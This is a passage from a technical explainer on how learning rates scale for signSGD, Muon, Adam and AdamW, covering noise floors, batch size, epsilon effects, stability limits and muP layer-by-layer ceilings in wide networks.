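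This procedure finds the best rate for the next few steps, which can differ from the best rate for a whole run. With a fixed data budget, a larger batch also means fewer steps, which favours a higher rate. In the language-model sweep, where each run used the full data budget, the best rate was still rising at the largest batch size, 2 million tokens.

苏 treats a surge as a sign that the optimizer suits the problem badly. SignSGD would take ideal steps, and its best rate would never fall, if the curvature along each weight were proportional to the size of its gradient and the weights did not interact. Where the best rate does fall, 苏 suggests changing the optimizer before lowering the rate. The same derivation shows that a larger batch always gives more progress per step at the best rate, even where that rate is falling.

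## Muon: taking the sign of a whole matrix

Muon applies the sign operation to a whole weight matrix at once, so unlike signSGD, it does not need each weight to match a single direction of curvature. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) designed it for the weight matrices of hidden layers, and developers of recent large language models, including Kimi K3, use variants of it.

Any matrix can be written as a rotation, a stretch along each axis and a second rotation. The stretch factors are its singular values. Muon keeps both rotations of the gradient matrix G = UΣVᵀ and replaces every nonzero singular value in Σ with one:

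Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η UVᵀ

A gradient with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 1. Muon's update for this gradient has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which stretches both directions by a factor of 1. SignSGD's update has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which stretches (1, 1) by a factor of 2 and maps (1, −1) to zero. If the gradient is rotated, Muon's update rotates with it, but signSGD's generally doesn't.

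Muon takes the matrix sign of a running average of gradients, like Adam's m. Computing exact singular values is slow, so Muon uses about five steps of the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications and brings most singular values close to one.

### One equation for both optimizers

*Phases of Muon* (Paquette and colleagues) compares the two optimizers on least squares with an N × N weight matrix W. Each example has two random vectors x and z of length N. The model predicts zᵀWx, and the target is zᵀW*x, with no label noise. The gradient from one example is the prediction error times the matrix zxᵀ. The gradient of a layer in a network has the same form, where x is the layer's input and z is the error signal passed back to it. N corresponds to the network's width, and the model has N² weights.

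If all the variances equal one, both optimizers follow the same equation for the risk R:

average change in R per step = −2ηa√R + η²b/2

Only the drift constant a and the noise constant b differ between signSGD and Muon. For signSGD, each of the N² weights moves by η, so b = N². The noise in each gradient entry has standard deviation √(2R/B), so the rule for the average sign of a noisy number gives a = √(B/π). For Muon without momentum and with B much larger than N, the update has N singular values of one, so b = N, and a is about 0.60√(B/N).

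Drift and noise balance at R = (ηb/4a)², which gives the noise floors:

signSGD: πη²N⁴/(16B) ≈ 0.20 η²N⁴/B

Muon: ≈ 0.17 η²N³/B

SignSGD's floor has the same form as the floor for a parameter vector, with N² in place of d, and averaging over the batch divides it by B. To keep the floor fixed at a constant batch size, signSGD's learning rate must fall as 1/N², inversely with the number of weights, and Muon's must fall as N^(−3/2). If N quadruples, signSGD's learning rate must be 16 times smaller and Muon's 8 times smaller.

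In simulations of Muon with N = 256 and momentum 0.9, the equation predicted the loss to within 2%. Paquette and colleagues also prove that the loss follows such equations as N and B grow in proportion, for a slightly smoothed version of Muon and over a limited training time.

### Why Muon's learning rate is larger

At risk R, the learning rate that lowers the loss most is 2a√R/b, which removes a fraction 2a²/b of the risk per step. The table gives both, with the effective batch size B_eff explained below.

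| | signSGD | Muon, no momentum, B ≫ N | Muon with momentum, B_eff ≪ N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift constant a | 0.56 √B | 0.60 √(B/N) | 0.28 |
| Noise constant b | N² | N | N²/(2B) |
| Best η, divided by √R | 1.13 √B/N² | 1.20 √B/N^(3/2) | 1.13 B/N² |
| Fraction of risk removed per step | 0.64 B/N² | 0.72 B/N² | 0.32 B/N² |

At large batch, Muon's best learning rate is about √N times signSGD's, mostly because Muon's updates have smaller entries. The entries of a signSGD update are ±1. A Muon update has a total length of √N spread over N² entries, so a typical entry has size 1/√N, or 1/64 when N = 4,096. Muon therefore needs a learning rate √N times larger to move the weights equally far.

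Momentum changes the result when the batch is small. Averaging over recent steps gives Muon an effective batch of B_eff = B(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), which is 39B at β₁ = 0.95. If B_eff is still well below N, many directions of the running average contain only old gradients that have almost faded away, and exact Muon restores those directions to full size. The same stale noise then enters many successive updates, which raises the noise constant from N to about N²/(2B), so the best learning rate is only √B times signSGD's.

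Muon as used in practice is less sensitive to this, because its five Newton–Schulz steps leave the directions with the smallest singular values small. At B_eff = N/16, the best learning rate with five steps was six to eight times the best rate for exact Muon. Without momentum, the update has no stale directions from earlier gradients, and the ratio of Muon's best rate to signSGD's at small batch is N/√B.

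### The conversion rule in language-model training

The √N factor matches a rule that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, had already found by measuring updates. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) shows that the entries of a Muon update have a typical size of 1/√max(p, q) for a matrix with p rows and q columns. The entries of an AdamW update are usually between 0.2 and 0.4 before multiplication by the learning rate. The rule therefore multiplies Muon's update by 0.2√max(p, q) so that Muon can use the learning rate already tuned for AdamW.

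"Muon is Scalable for LLM Training" tested the shape factor on a model with 800 million weights, in which some matrices were four times as wide as they were tall. Validation loss was 2.812 when the factor depended only on the hidden width, and 2.789 when it depended on each matrix's larger side. The paper then compared the two optimizers on five models of 399 million to 1.5 billion weights, using the settings tuned for AdamW for both. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss.

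These runs are well inside the large-batch regime. The smallest model had a width of 1,536 and trained on 96 passages of about 8,000 tokens per step. Each token contributes one zxᵀ term to a layer's gradient, so B is about 500 times N. Tokens from one passage are not independent, which reduces the effective B, but momentum increases it.

The rule is now common, but its constant varies. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), Kimi K2 used 0.2 and DeepSeek-V4 used 0.18. The rule does not guarantee the best rate. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) applied it to two language models and still found that Muon's tuned peak rates, 0.005 and 0.004, were higher than AdamW's.

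The original version of Muon multiplies the update by √max(1, p/q) instead, which is 1 for a square matrix of any size. PyTorch offers both versions and uses the original by default, so a learning rate reported for Muon is hard to interpret without knowing the version. The difference can also distort comparisons between optimizers. In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the original version at its usual high rate moved the hidden weights 3.53 times as far per step as AdamW. Matching the step sizes removed Muon's advantage late in training.

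### Equal variances: a larger rate but no faster training

In the least-squares problem with equal variances, Muon's larger learning rate brings almost no gain. Muon and signSGD both need a number of steps proportional to N²/B (last row of the table). Paquette and colleagues find that one Muon step is worth between 0.5 and 1.46 signSGD steps at any batch size, momentum and N. A single Newton–Schulz step, which is almost the same as SGD with a normalized gradient, is worth about 1.57 signSGD steps, more than either.

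*When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a matrix of fixed size. If the gradient noise is Gaussian, equally large in every entry and much larger than the true gradient, Muon's average step is the true gradient times a constant, so SGD with a suitable learning rate would make the same average progress. Although each Muon update has equal singular values, the average over many noisy updates does not. When noise dominates, Muon can therefore speed up the slow directions only if the noise has some structure.

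### Unequal variances: who wins where

Unequal variances provide that structure. Suppose z has variance μᵢ = i^(−2α) in direction i, while x still has equal variances. The average gradient in direction i is μᵢ times the error in the weights, and its noise is proportional to √μᵢ. At large batch sizes, Muon evens out the noise, which in effect divides the gradient in direction i by √μᵢ, so learning speed becomes proportional to √μᵢ instead of μᵢ. Muon makes this correction after any rotation, but signSGD makes it only if each direction belongs to one row of the matrix.

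To compare the optimizers fairly, Paquette and colleagues give each the constant learning rate that puts its noise floor at a target loss, and count the steps until the loss is within a factor of 4 of the target. At those rates, and up to constant factors, the learning speed in direction i is

signSGD: μᵢ / (μ₁ + … + μ_N)

Muon: √μᵢ / (√μ₁ + … + √μ_N)

With α = 0.75 and N = 1,024, signSGD puts 39% of its speed into the first direction and 0.04% into the hundredth, while Muon puts 5% into the first and 0.16% into the hundredth. Muon is therefore better when much of the loss is in slow directions, and signSGD when the first few directions matter most.

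The share of the loss in slow directions depends on the target. If the squared weights to be learned decay as i^(−2β), with α and β as in the power-law sections, the best optimizers for large N are as follows.

| Variance decay | Target decay | Faster optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| α > 1 | β < α + 1/2 | Muon |
| α > 1 | β > α + 1/2 | equal up to a constant |
| 1/2 < α < 1 | β < 2α − 1/2 | signSGD for a rough target, Muon for an accurate one |
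| 1/2 < α < 1 | β > 2α − 1/2 | signSGD |
| α < 1/2 | β > 1/2 | signSGD |
| α < 1/2 | β < 1/2 | signSGD, or equal for a loss below N^(−(2α+2β−1)) |

When α is above 1, the sum of the √μᵢ stays bounded as N grows, so Muon loses only a constant factor of speed in the leading directions. When α is below 1, the sum grows with N, and Muon spreads its speed over more and more directions.

The third row depends on the target loss. At α = 0.75 and β = 0.35, reaching a loss 16 times lower takes about 32 times as many steps with signSGD and 6 times as many with Muon. Muon is faster than signSGD once the target is below about N^(−0.4), or 0.06 for N = 1,024. At α = 0.75 and β = 1.5, signSGD is about 2.4 times faster at every target.

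### Why batch size decides the outcome

The table holds only if B is at least N. A gradient from B examples is a sum of B matrices of the form zxᵀ, so it contains information about at most B directions. When B_eff is much smaller than N, Muon corrects the learning speed only in roughly the first B_eff directions if α is above 1/2, and in fewer if α is below 1/2. In the remaining directions, its speed is proportional to μᵢ, as with signSGD after a random rotation. Muon's advantage comes from correcting the slow directions, and these lose the correction first as the batch shrinks.

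In theory, momentum should help by enlarging the effective batch. In simulations with N = 1,024 and B = 2,048, the predicted noise floor was accurate to within 6% for momentum between 0.9 and 0.99, but reaching the target took 2 to 8 times as many steps as predicted at 0.9 and 5 to 30 times as many at 0.99. Early in training, the running average is mostly signal, so averaging away noise helps little, and stale gradients slow the run further. At equal noise floors, Muon was slower with momentum than without it in these tests.

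### Rare facts and structured noise

Text also has structure because some facts appear far more often than others. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a matrix that stores question-answer pairs with different frequencies, trained with exact gradients. Gradient descent learns each pair at a speed proportional to its frequency, while Muon learns them all at nearly the same speed. The paper also considers noisy labels and groups of pairs whose frequencies fall as the group's rank to the power −2. In that case, after T steps, Muon's excess loss falls about as T^(−2), and gradient descent's falls no faster than about T^(−1/2).

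Chen and colleagues replace the exact gradients with batches. Without momentum, a pair that is missing from a batch gets no update from Muon. For two pairs, they prove that Muon keeps learning balanced only if the batch size exceeds

log 2 / (−log(1 − p)) ≈ 0.69/p

where p is the frequency of the rarer pair. At the threshold, half of all batches contain only the common pair. A pair with a frequency of 5% needs a batch of 14, and one with a frequency of 0.1% needs a batch of 693. With one example per step and p = 5%, the rare pair learns 19 times more slowly than the common one. In simulations with many pairs, the learning speed of each depended mainly on its expected number of appearances per batch, Bp.

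Noisy labels add a second limit, because even a pair that appears often can have an unreliable gradient once the model is close to the best solution. Near that solution, an approximate calculation gives a learning speed proportional to √(Bp) for Muon and to p for SGD. In simulations, Muon's speed grew as p^0.494. The frequency p plays the same role as the variance μᵢ in the least-squares problem, where Muon's speed also scales with the square root.

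SignSGD can also unlearn rare pairs. When the question vectors are rotated, a batch that contains only the common pair can push the rare pair's weights the wrong way. Chen and colleagues simulated a rotation of 1.15 radians with one example per step and a rare pair that appeared 5% of the time. SignSGD steadily unlearned the rare pair, while Muon slowly learned it. Chen and colleagues' theorem guarantees that signSGD fails this way at these settings for batches of up to six examples.

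Momentum lets Muon use a smaller batch here too, because the running average includes gradients from pairs missing from the current batch. But the average lags behind the weights, more so at higher learning rates. Chen and colleagues derive a sufficient range for the momentum setting, η ≪ 1 − β₁ ≪ Bp. Rare pairs require averaging over many steps, which works only with a low learning rate.

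## When Adam behaves like signSGD

Adam is identical to signSGD only with both running averages switched off, and nobody trains that way. Balles and Hennig, in *Dissecting Adam* (2017), compare the two by splitting Adam's update into a direction and a size. For each weight, the direction is the sign of the running average m. If ε is negligible, the size follows from simple algebra:

m/√v = sign(m) × 1/√(1 + (v − m²)/m²)

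Since v is the average squared gradient, v − m² estimates the gradient's variance. If a weight's gradient is steady, this variance is almost zero and the weight moves by about η per step, as in signSGD. A noisy gradient gives shorter steps. At β₁ = 0.9, a weight whose gradient is pure noise typically moves by √(0.1/1.9) η ≈ 0.23η, near the low end of the range Moonshot AI reported for AdamW.

Balles and colleagues tested how much the size matters by comparing Adam with two variants built from this split. Both variants performed much like Adam, and the researchers concluded that Adam is mainly a scaled signSGD with momentum. But similar performance does not show how the best learning rate changes with model size.

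### One large gradient

Suppose a weight's gradient is 0.01 at every step except one late in training, when it is 1. With the learning rates in the table, the updates at the ordinary steps are the same size for each optimizer.

| | SGD, η = 0.1 | signSGD, η = 0.001 | Adam, η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Step when the large gradient arrives | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0033 |
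| Total movement due to the large gradient | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.030 |
| Ordinary step soon afterwards | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

If a weight's gradient is usually 0.01 but is 1 for a single step, SGD moves the weight a hundred times as far as usual on that step, and signSGD moves it no farther than usual. Adam multiplies the squared gradient by 0.001 when adding it to v, so √v rises to 0.033. The large gradient stays in m for a few dozen steps and moves the weight about as far as 30 ordinary steps would. A larger gradient would hardly change this, because the total cannot exceed about 1/√(1 − β₂) ≈ 32 ordinary steps.

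Adam also shortens the steps that follow. They start at 30% of their usual length and reach only 71% after 2,300 steps. By the time v has recovered, the weight has lost about 1,500 normal steps of progress.

The average of squares has the opposite effect on weights that rarely receive a gradient. If a weight's gradient has size g once every 100 steps and is zero otherwise, √v is g/10. Adam then moves the weight by about 10η per nonzero gradient, while signSGD moves it by η.

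### Conjectures about Adam's scaling

Batch noise can make Adam behave like signSGD even when β₂ is far from zero, as with the default of 0.999. When the noise in a weight's gradient has a standard deviation σ much larger than the true gradient g, signSGD's average step is −0.80ηg/σ, as in the earlier sections. Adam divides by √v ≈ σ, so its average step is −ηg/σ. Each gradient contributes random movement with variance η² under both rules.

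Xiao and colleagues apply this idea to linear regression, without a proof. They ignore β₁, because momentum of this kind acts in large regression problems only as a change of learning rate. They take β₂ close enough to 1 that v equals the average squared gradient. In a large model the prediction error hardly depends on any single input, so this average is the variance of the weight's input times 2P, where P is the risk including label noise. Adam's update then becomes

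θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/√(2P)) D⁻¹ gₜ

where D again holds the standard deviations of the inputs. SignSGD has the same division by D and the same effective learning rate, up to a constant. Xiao and colleagues conjecture that the two should follow nearly identical paths when the label noise is well behaved.

The constants do differ. With a batch of one and Gaussian label noise, or none, the formulas make Adam's drift π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as large as signSGD's at the same η. For equal input variances without label noise, this gives:

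| | signSGD | Adam, by the heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | 0.31 (ηd)² | 0.125 (ηd)² |
| Best learning rate at risk R | 0.90 √R/d | 1.41 √R/d |

The best learning rates for signSGD and Adam both fall as 1/d, so a rule for scaling signSGD's learning rate with d would also work for Adam. However, a learning rate tuned for signSGD would be too low for Adam.

Adam stops behaving like signSGD when the label noise is unusual. If the noise is always +1 or −1 and the risk R is 0.05, signSGD's drift is about 70 times smaller than Adam's. With Cauchy noise, the average squared gradient is infinite, so the formula for Adam no longer applies.

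The heuristic is also valid only if the loss changes little over the steps that v averages over, about 1,000 at the default β₂. In the equal-variance problem, the approximate Adam reduces the risk by at most a fraction 1/d per step, so the default β₂ meets this condition only when d is well above 1,000.

Kim and colleagues put this approximate Adam into the power-law regression. Their equation for the loss in each direction has one term that signSGD's lacks, because Adam's step still grows with the error on the current example. The ratio of this term to the drift is η/√L. The noise floor keeps √L above roughly ηM^(1−min(α, 1/2)), so with 10,000 weights and α above 1/2 the extra term is at most about 1% of the drift. Without this term, Adam has the same four loss terms as signSGD, so it has the same compute-optimal learning rates. Kim and colleagues conjecture that this holds when β₂ is close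 enough to 1.

The conjecture was tested in experiments with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The measured exponents for the compute-optimal loss and the best model size matched the signSGD predictions well. The experiments did not measure the exponent of the best learning rate, so the loss exponent is only indirect evidence for its predicted value.

Wang and colleagues' loss formula for signSGD also fitted Adam's loss curves in their language-model runs. The same √B appears for signSGD and Adam because Adam divides by √v, and the noise in v falls as 1/B. Those runs used a single model size, so they do not test how Adam's learning rate should change with the number of weights.

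### AdamW with batch noise

Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues describe AdamW without assuming a regression problem, using three linked equations for the weights, the gradient average m and the average of squares v. The average m moves towards the true gradient g, with batch noise added, and v moves towards g² + σ². Each weight moves by −m/√v and also shrinks in proportion to its size, at a rate w called the weight decay. The equations hold in the limit of small η, with 1 − β₂ shrinking in proportion to η.

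Unlike an earlier derivation by Malladi and colleagues, this one does not require the noise to be much larger than the gradient. In simulations, the new equations tracked the loss of AdamW on a small transformer and an image network.

Near a minimum, the equations give the final loss. For a quadratic function with d weights, the same curvature h in every direction and gradient noise σ, it is

(ηd/4) × σ / (1 + wσ/h)

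Without weight decay, Adam's final loss is 0.25 ηdσ, compared with 0.31 ηdσ for signSGD. Both grow in proportion to η and d, so η must fall as 1/d to keep the final loss constant at a fixed noise level. β₁ and β₂ do not appear in the formula, but in the simulations they changed how fast training converged and which minimum it reached.

With weight decay, the loss levels off at ηdh/(4w) however large the noise becomes. It no longer levels off if the user instead adds the penalty to the loss, as older versions of Adam did. Adam then divides the pull towards zero by √v, which weakens it as the noise grows. The ηdh/(4w) result assumes that the best weights are all zero, so weight decay pulls the weights towards the solution. Real models have nonzero solutions, so weight decay also pulls the weights away from them.

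The loss bound implies that if the batch grows by a factor of κ², the learning rate, weight decay, 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ should all grow by κ. Scaling 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ keeps Adam's moving averages changing at the same speed relative to the weights. For a batch four times as large, all four quantities double.

| Setting | Original | Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues | Malladi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
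| Learning rate | η | 2η | 2η |
| Weight decay | w | 2w | not covered |
| β₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| β₂ | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 |

Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηw. The new rule makes this fraction four times as large, but training on the same data takes a quarter as many steps, so the total shrinkage stays the same. On a quadratic function, leaving the weight decay unscaled changed the final loss.

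The two rules for β preserve different quantities, and Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues see no theoretical reason to prefer either. They tested their rule on a language model with 160 million weights and suggest that it might work better in practice.

### The stability limit without batch noise

Gradient descent is stable on a quadratic function if the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, is below 2/η. With a running average of gradients, the limit rises to

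2(1 + β₁) / ((1 − β₁) η)

which is 38/η for β₁ = 0.9. Adam also divides each weight's movement by √v, so the relevant quantity is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest curvature after this division.

Cohen and colleagues measured the preconditioned sharpness during training in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022). They began with "frozen Adam", which keeps the divisors fixed throughout training. At a range of learning rates, the preconditioned sharpness rose until it settled at 38/η. They then trained a fully connected network with ordinary Adam, computing each gradient on the whole CIFAR-10 training set, and the preconditioned sharpness again settled close to 38/η at every learning rate. A developer therefore can't calculate the limit on the learning rate once from the curvature at the start of training.

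When Adam trains a single weight with a quadratic loss, the gradient shrinks as the weight approaches its target, and Adam's divisor, √v, eventually shrinks too. The steps become too long, and the weight starts to overshoot. Overshooting enlarges the gradient, which raises √v and shortens the steps again. The two effects balance when the weight jumps back and forth across the target, landing η/38 away on each side.

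Adam's jumps are 19 times shorter than signSGD's, but both are proportional to η. With d weights that jump this way, the remaining loss is proportional to dη², so the learning rate needed to reach a fixed loss falls as d^(−1/2). signSGD with exact gradients has the same exponent.

With small batches, gradient noise keeps √v large, which lowers the preconditioned sharpness. The noise floor then usually matters more than the stability limit. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a proof of oscillation in the noise-free case.

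### Epsilon in wide networks

The constant ε in Adam's denominator can make Adam behave like SGD. For a weight with a steady gradient G, the step is ηG/(G + ε). If G is much larger than ε, the step is about η. If G is much smaller than ε, the step is about (η/ε)G, which is an SGD step with learning rate η/ε.

Gradients shrink as networks get wider, so any fixed ε eventually becomes too large. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* calculates how fast they shrink under four parameterizations, which are recipes for initializing and scaling each layer. The four are the standard parameterization, muP, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parameterization and the mean-field parameterization. The last two start the hidden weights at a larger size and multiply the layer's output by a small constant, which also makes the gradients smaller.

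If a hidden-layer gradient is 10⁻⁶ at a width of 1,024, an ε of 10⁻⁸ shortens Adam's step by only 1%.

| Parameterization | Hidden gradient falls as | Gradient at width 16,384 | Step as a share of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | n^(−1/2) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 96% |
| NTK, muP | n^(−1) | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 86% |
| Mean-field | n^(−3/2) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 61% |

If ε shortens Adam's steps, a sweep over widths would give a misleading exponent for the best learning rate, because a higher rate partly makes up for the shorter steps. In the paper's language-model experiments, the rules for scaling each layer's learning rate with width should have kept the best base rate constant. It was nearly constant for three of the parameterizations, but for mean-field it rose as n^0.26, where n is the width. Correcting for ε reduced the discrepancy.

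The problem also occurs in standard models. Wortsman and colleagues (2023) saw gradient norms approach 10⁻⁸ in models with 1.2 billion weights. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a model with 4.6 billion weights.

*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* compares three remedies against a baseline of ε = 10⁻⁹:

- a much smaller constant, 10⁻¹⁵;
- a separate ε for each layer, which shrinks with width at the same rate as that layer's gradient;
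- Adam-atan2, which removes ε altogether.

Adam-atan2 replaces the division m/(√v + ε) with the arctangent of m/√v. The atan2 function in standard software libraries takes m and √v separately and returns zero when both are zero, so no ε is needed. Without ε, multiplying all the gradients by a positive constant leaves the update unchanged, however small the gradients are. The arctangent is close to the ratio itself when the ratio is small (0.3 becomes 0.29) and levels off at π/2 ≈ 1.57 when it is large. In the earlier example, the large gradient gives a ratio of 3.3, which Adam-atan2 reduces to 1.28, closer to signSGD's fixed step of 1.

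All three remedies worked about equally well in models of up to 26.8 billion weights. They lowered the loss substantially for mean-field and modestly for NTK, with larger gains in larger models, but made no difference for the standard parameterization or muP. In exact arithmetic without ε, and with suitable learning rates, NTK is equivalent to the standard parameterization and mean-field is equivalent to muP. Correcting ε nearly eliminated the measured gaps within each pair.

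The simplest remedy is a smaller ε, but training became unstable when ε was too small and reached a worse loss when it was too large. According to the paper, the usual 10⁻⁸ is acceptable for models with up to a billion weights in the standard parameterization, though 10⁻¹² or 10⁻¹⁵ may be slightly better. Larger models and the other parameterizations need a smaller ε, a separate ε for each layer, or Adam-atan2.

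## Wide neural networks: the ceiling layer by layer

A neural network has several layers of weights, whereas a regression model has one. The network's width n affects each layer differently, so researchers derive a separate learning-rate ceiling for each by calculating how much one update changes the activations, the numbers that each unit passes to the next layer. In this theory, training is stable if the activations keep the same typical size at every width and the predictions do not grow with n. Batch noise set the ceilings in the regression problems, but it does not affect these.

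The network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. An embedding layer turns the inputs into n activations, hidden layers multiply them by n × n weight matrices, and a readout layer turns the last n activations into predictions.

### One update to a hidden layer

Each hidden unit in a network of width n adds up n products of a weight and an incoming activation. The standard parameterization initializes the weights as independent random numbers of typical size 1/√n. If the activations have a typical size of 1, the products have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of √n × 1/√n = 1 at any width.

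The gradient for the weight from unit j to unit i is sᵢhⱼ, where hⱼ is the incoming activation and sᵢ is the error signal, the rate at which the loss changes with unit i's activation. The error signal passes back through the readout weights, which have size 1/√n, so the gradient entries also have size 1/√n.

Now take one SGD step on an example and run the same example again. The activation of unit i changes by

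−η sᵢ (h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)

The squares are all positive, so nothing cancels and the sum is about n. The change is η × 1/√n × n = η√n, so the ceiling is proportional to 1/√n.

SignSGD moves the same weight by η in the direction set by the signs of sᵢ and hⱼ. The activation changes by

−η sign(sᵢ) (|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₙ|)

This is about ηn, so the ceiling is proportional to 1/n. Adam's updates also have entries of about η, which gives the same exponent.

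With η = 0.001 and a width of 1,024, one SGD step changes a hidden activation by about 0.03, while one signSGD or Adam step changes it by about 1, which is as large as the activation itself. At a width of 4,096, the change is about 0.06 for SGD and 4 for signSGD and Adam. To keep the changes the same size as at a width of 1,024, we must halve SGD's learning rate and divide signSGD's and Adam's by four.

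Adam's rule is easier to derive than SGD's because it doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. According to *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Adam's ceiling depends only on the number of inputs to the layer. It scales as 1/n if that number grows with the width and is constant if it does not. SGD's ceiling also depends on the size of the layer's gradient, which the other layers influence.

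### The embedding and readout layers

In a language model, the embedding layer looks up a stored list of n numbers for each word. Each first-layer activation is one of these numbers, so there is no sum over n. The gradient entries again have size 1/√n. An SGD step changes an activation by η/√n, so the ceiling rises as √n. An Adam step changes it by η, so the ceiling is constant.

In the readout layer, the gradient is the prediction error times an activation, which has size 1 at any width. Both optimizers change each weight by about η and each prediction by about ηn, so both ceilings are proportional to 1/n. This matches the regression results, since the readout layer alone is a linear regression on n inputs with variances of about 1. SGD's ceiling for regression was about 2 divided by the sum of the variances, which is 2/n here.

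The table sets all constants to 1.

| Layer | SGD's ceiling | n = 1,024 | n = 4,096 | Adam's ceiling | n = 1,024 | n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | √n | 32 | 64 | constant | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 0.031 | 0.016 | 1/n | 0.00098 | 0.00024 |
| Readout | 1/n | 0.00098 | 0.00024 | 1/n | 0.00098 | 0.00024 |

The absolute values mean little, because the true constants depend on the network and the data. The theory predicts only how each value changes with width.

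A single learning rate for the whole network can't exceed the lowest ceiling of any layer, which falls as 1/n for both SGD and Adam. With SGD at η = 1/n and a width of 4,096, one step changes the predictions by about 1, the hidden activations by 1/64, and the embedding layer by about 1/262,000, so the embedding layer barely trains. With Adam, the hidden and readout layers have matching ceilings, and only the embedding layer trains more slowly. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) attributes most of the standard parameterization's trouble with AdamW to this slow embedding layer.

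### Alignment

SGD and signSGD change the activations so much because the weight update points along the activations it multiplies. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* measures this with an alignment exponent p, defined by

size of the change in activations = n^p × size of the weight update × size of the activations

where "size" means the typical size of one entry. With full alignment, all n products have the same sign and p = 1. With no alignment, the signs are random and p = 1/2. At a width of 4,096, the sum is 4,096 times as large as one product in the first case and 64 times as large in the second.

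Adam's ceiling in the hidden and readout layers is n^(−p). SGD's is n^(1/2−p) in the hidden layers and n^(−p) in the readout layer. Without alignment, each of these ceilings is √n times higher.

| Layer | SGD, aligned | SGD, not aligned | Adam, aligned | Adam, not aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | √n | √n | constant | constant |
| Hidden | 1/√n | constant | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Readout | 1/n | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n |

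The calculation for the hidden layer gave full alignment because it ran the same example twice. If a second example produces activations h′, the sum in the SGD formula becomes h₁h′₁ + … + hₙh′ₙ. This sum is proportional to n only if the two examples produce similar activations. If the activations are unrelated, it is about √n. Over many steps, updates from different examples can partly cancel, so the total change in the weights may be less aligned than any single update. The exponents measured in language models lie between 1/2 and 1 and change during training.

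Alignment can also develop between layers. After an update, the readout layer has new weights and also receives changed activations. The changed activations alone shift each prediction by

v₁Δh₁ + v₂Δh₂ + … + vₙΔhₙ

where the v are the initial readout weights, of size 1/√n, and the Δh are the changes in the last hidden activations. The error signal that produced these changes came back through the same readout weights, so the signs of v and Δh may match. If they do, a change of about 1 in each activation shifts the prediction by n × 1/√n = √n, or 64 at a width of 4,096. The predictions would then grow with width whenever the hidden activations changed by a constant amount. No choice of learning rates could avoid this under the standard parameterization.

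### muP

muP removes this problem by making the initial readout weights √n times smaller, with an effective size of 1/n. Even if all n terms in the sum align, they shift the prediction by only n × 1/n = 1. The drawback is that the initial predictions are tiny, about 1/√n.

Yang and Hu introduced muP for SGD in *Tensor Programs IV* (2021). They wanted training to change a network's activations by the same amount at any large width, which they called feature learning. Without this, a very wide network can end up in a "kernel regime", where its activations hardly change and it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. muP is short for "maximal update parametrization", because every layer changes as much as stability allows. Yang, Hu and colleagues applied it to transformers trained with Adam in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), and Yang and Littwin worked out the infinite-width theory for Adam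 and similar optimizers in *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023).

According to *ShellElastic* (2026), the 2022 paper relies on the same heuristics for sums and for Adam's updates as the calculations above.

*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* expresses muP using multipliers, which are fixed numbers that scale both a layer's output and the gradient of its weights.

| Layer | Initial weight size | Multiplier | Gradient entry | SGD's ceiling | Adam's ceiling |
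|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1/√n | √n | 1/√n | constant | 1/√n |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 1 | 1/n | constant | 1/n |
| Readout | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n | constant | 1/√n |

In the hidden layers, the error signal now passes through readout weights of effective size 1/n, so the gradient entries are √n times smaller than under the standard parameterization. An aligned SGD step changes the activations by η × 1/n × n = η, so the ceiling no longer depends on width. In the readout layer, the multiplier acts once on the gradient and once on the output, so the prediction changes by 1/√n × n × η/√n = η, and the ceiling is again constant.

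Adam divides out the smaller gradients, so the entries of its hidden-layer updates still have size η. Because n of them add up, the ceiling on the learning rate still falls as 1/n. If the width grows from 1,024 to 4,096, a developer can keep SGD's learning rate unchanged in every layer, but Adam's must fall to a quarter in the hidden layers and to a half in the embedding and readout layers. For Adam, "the same learning rate at every width" therefore refers to a base rate, which the software multiplies by a power of the width that depends on the layer.

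The 2021 theory rules out the standard parameterization because it assumes that the initial readout weights are fully aligned with the changes in the last activations. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* drops this assumption. If they are not aligned, the sum above is of order 1 and the standard parameterization can also learn features, provided each layer gets the learning rate in the first table of this section.

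### Why the same network can have different exponents

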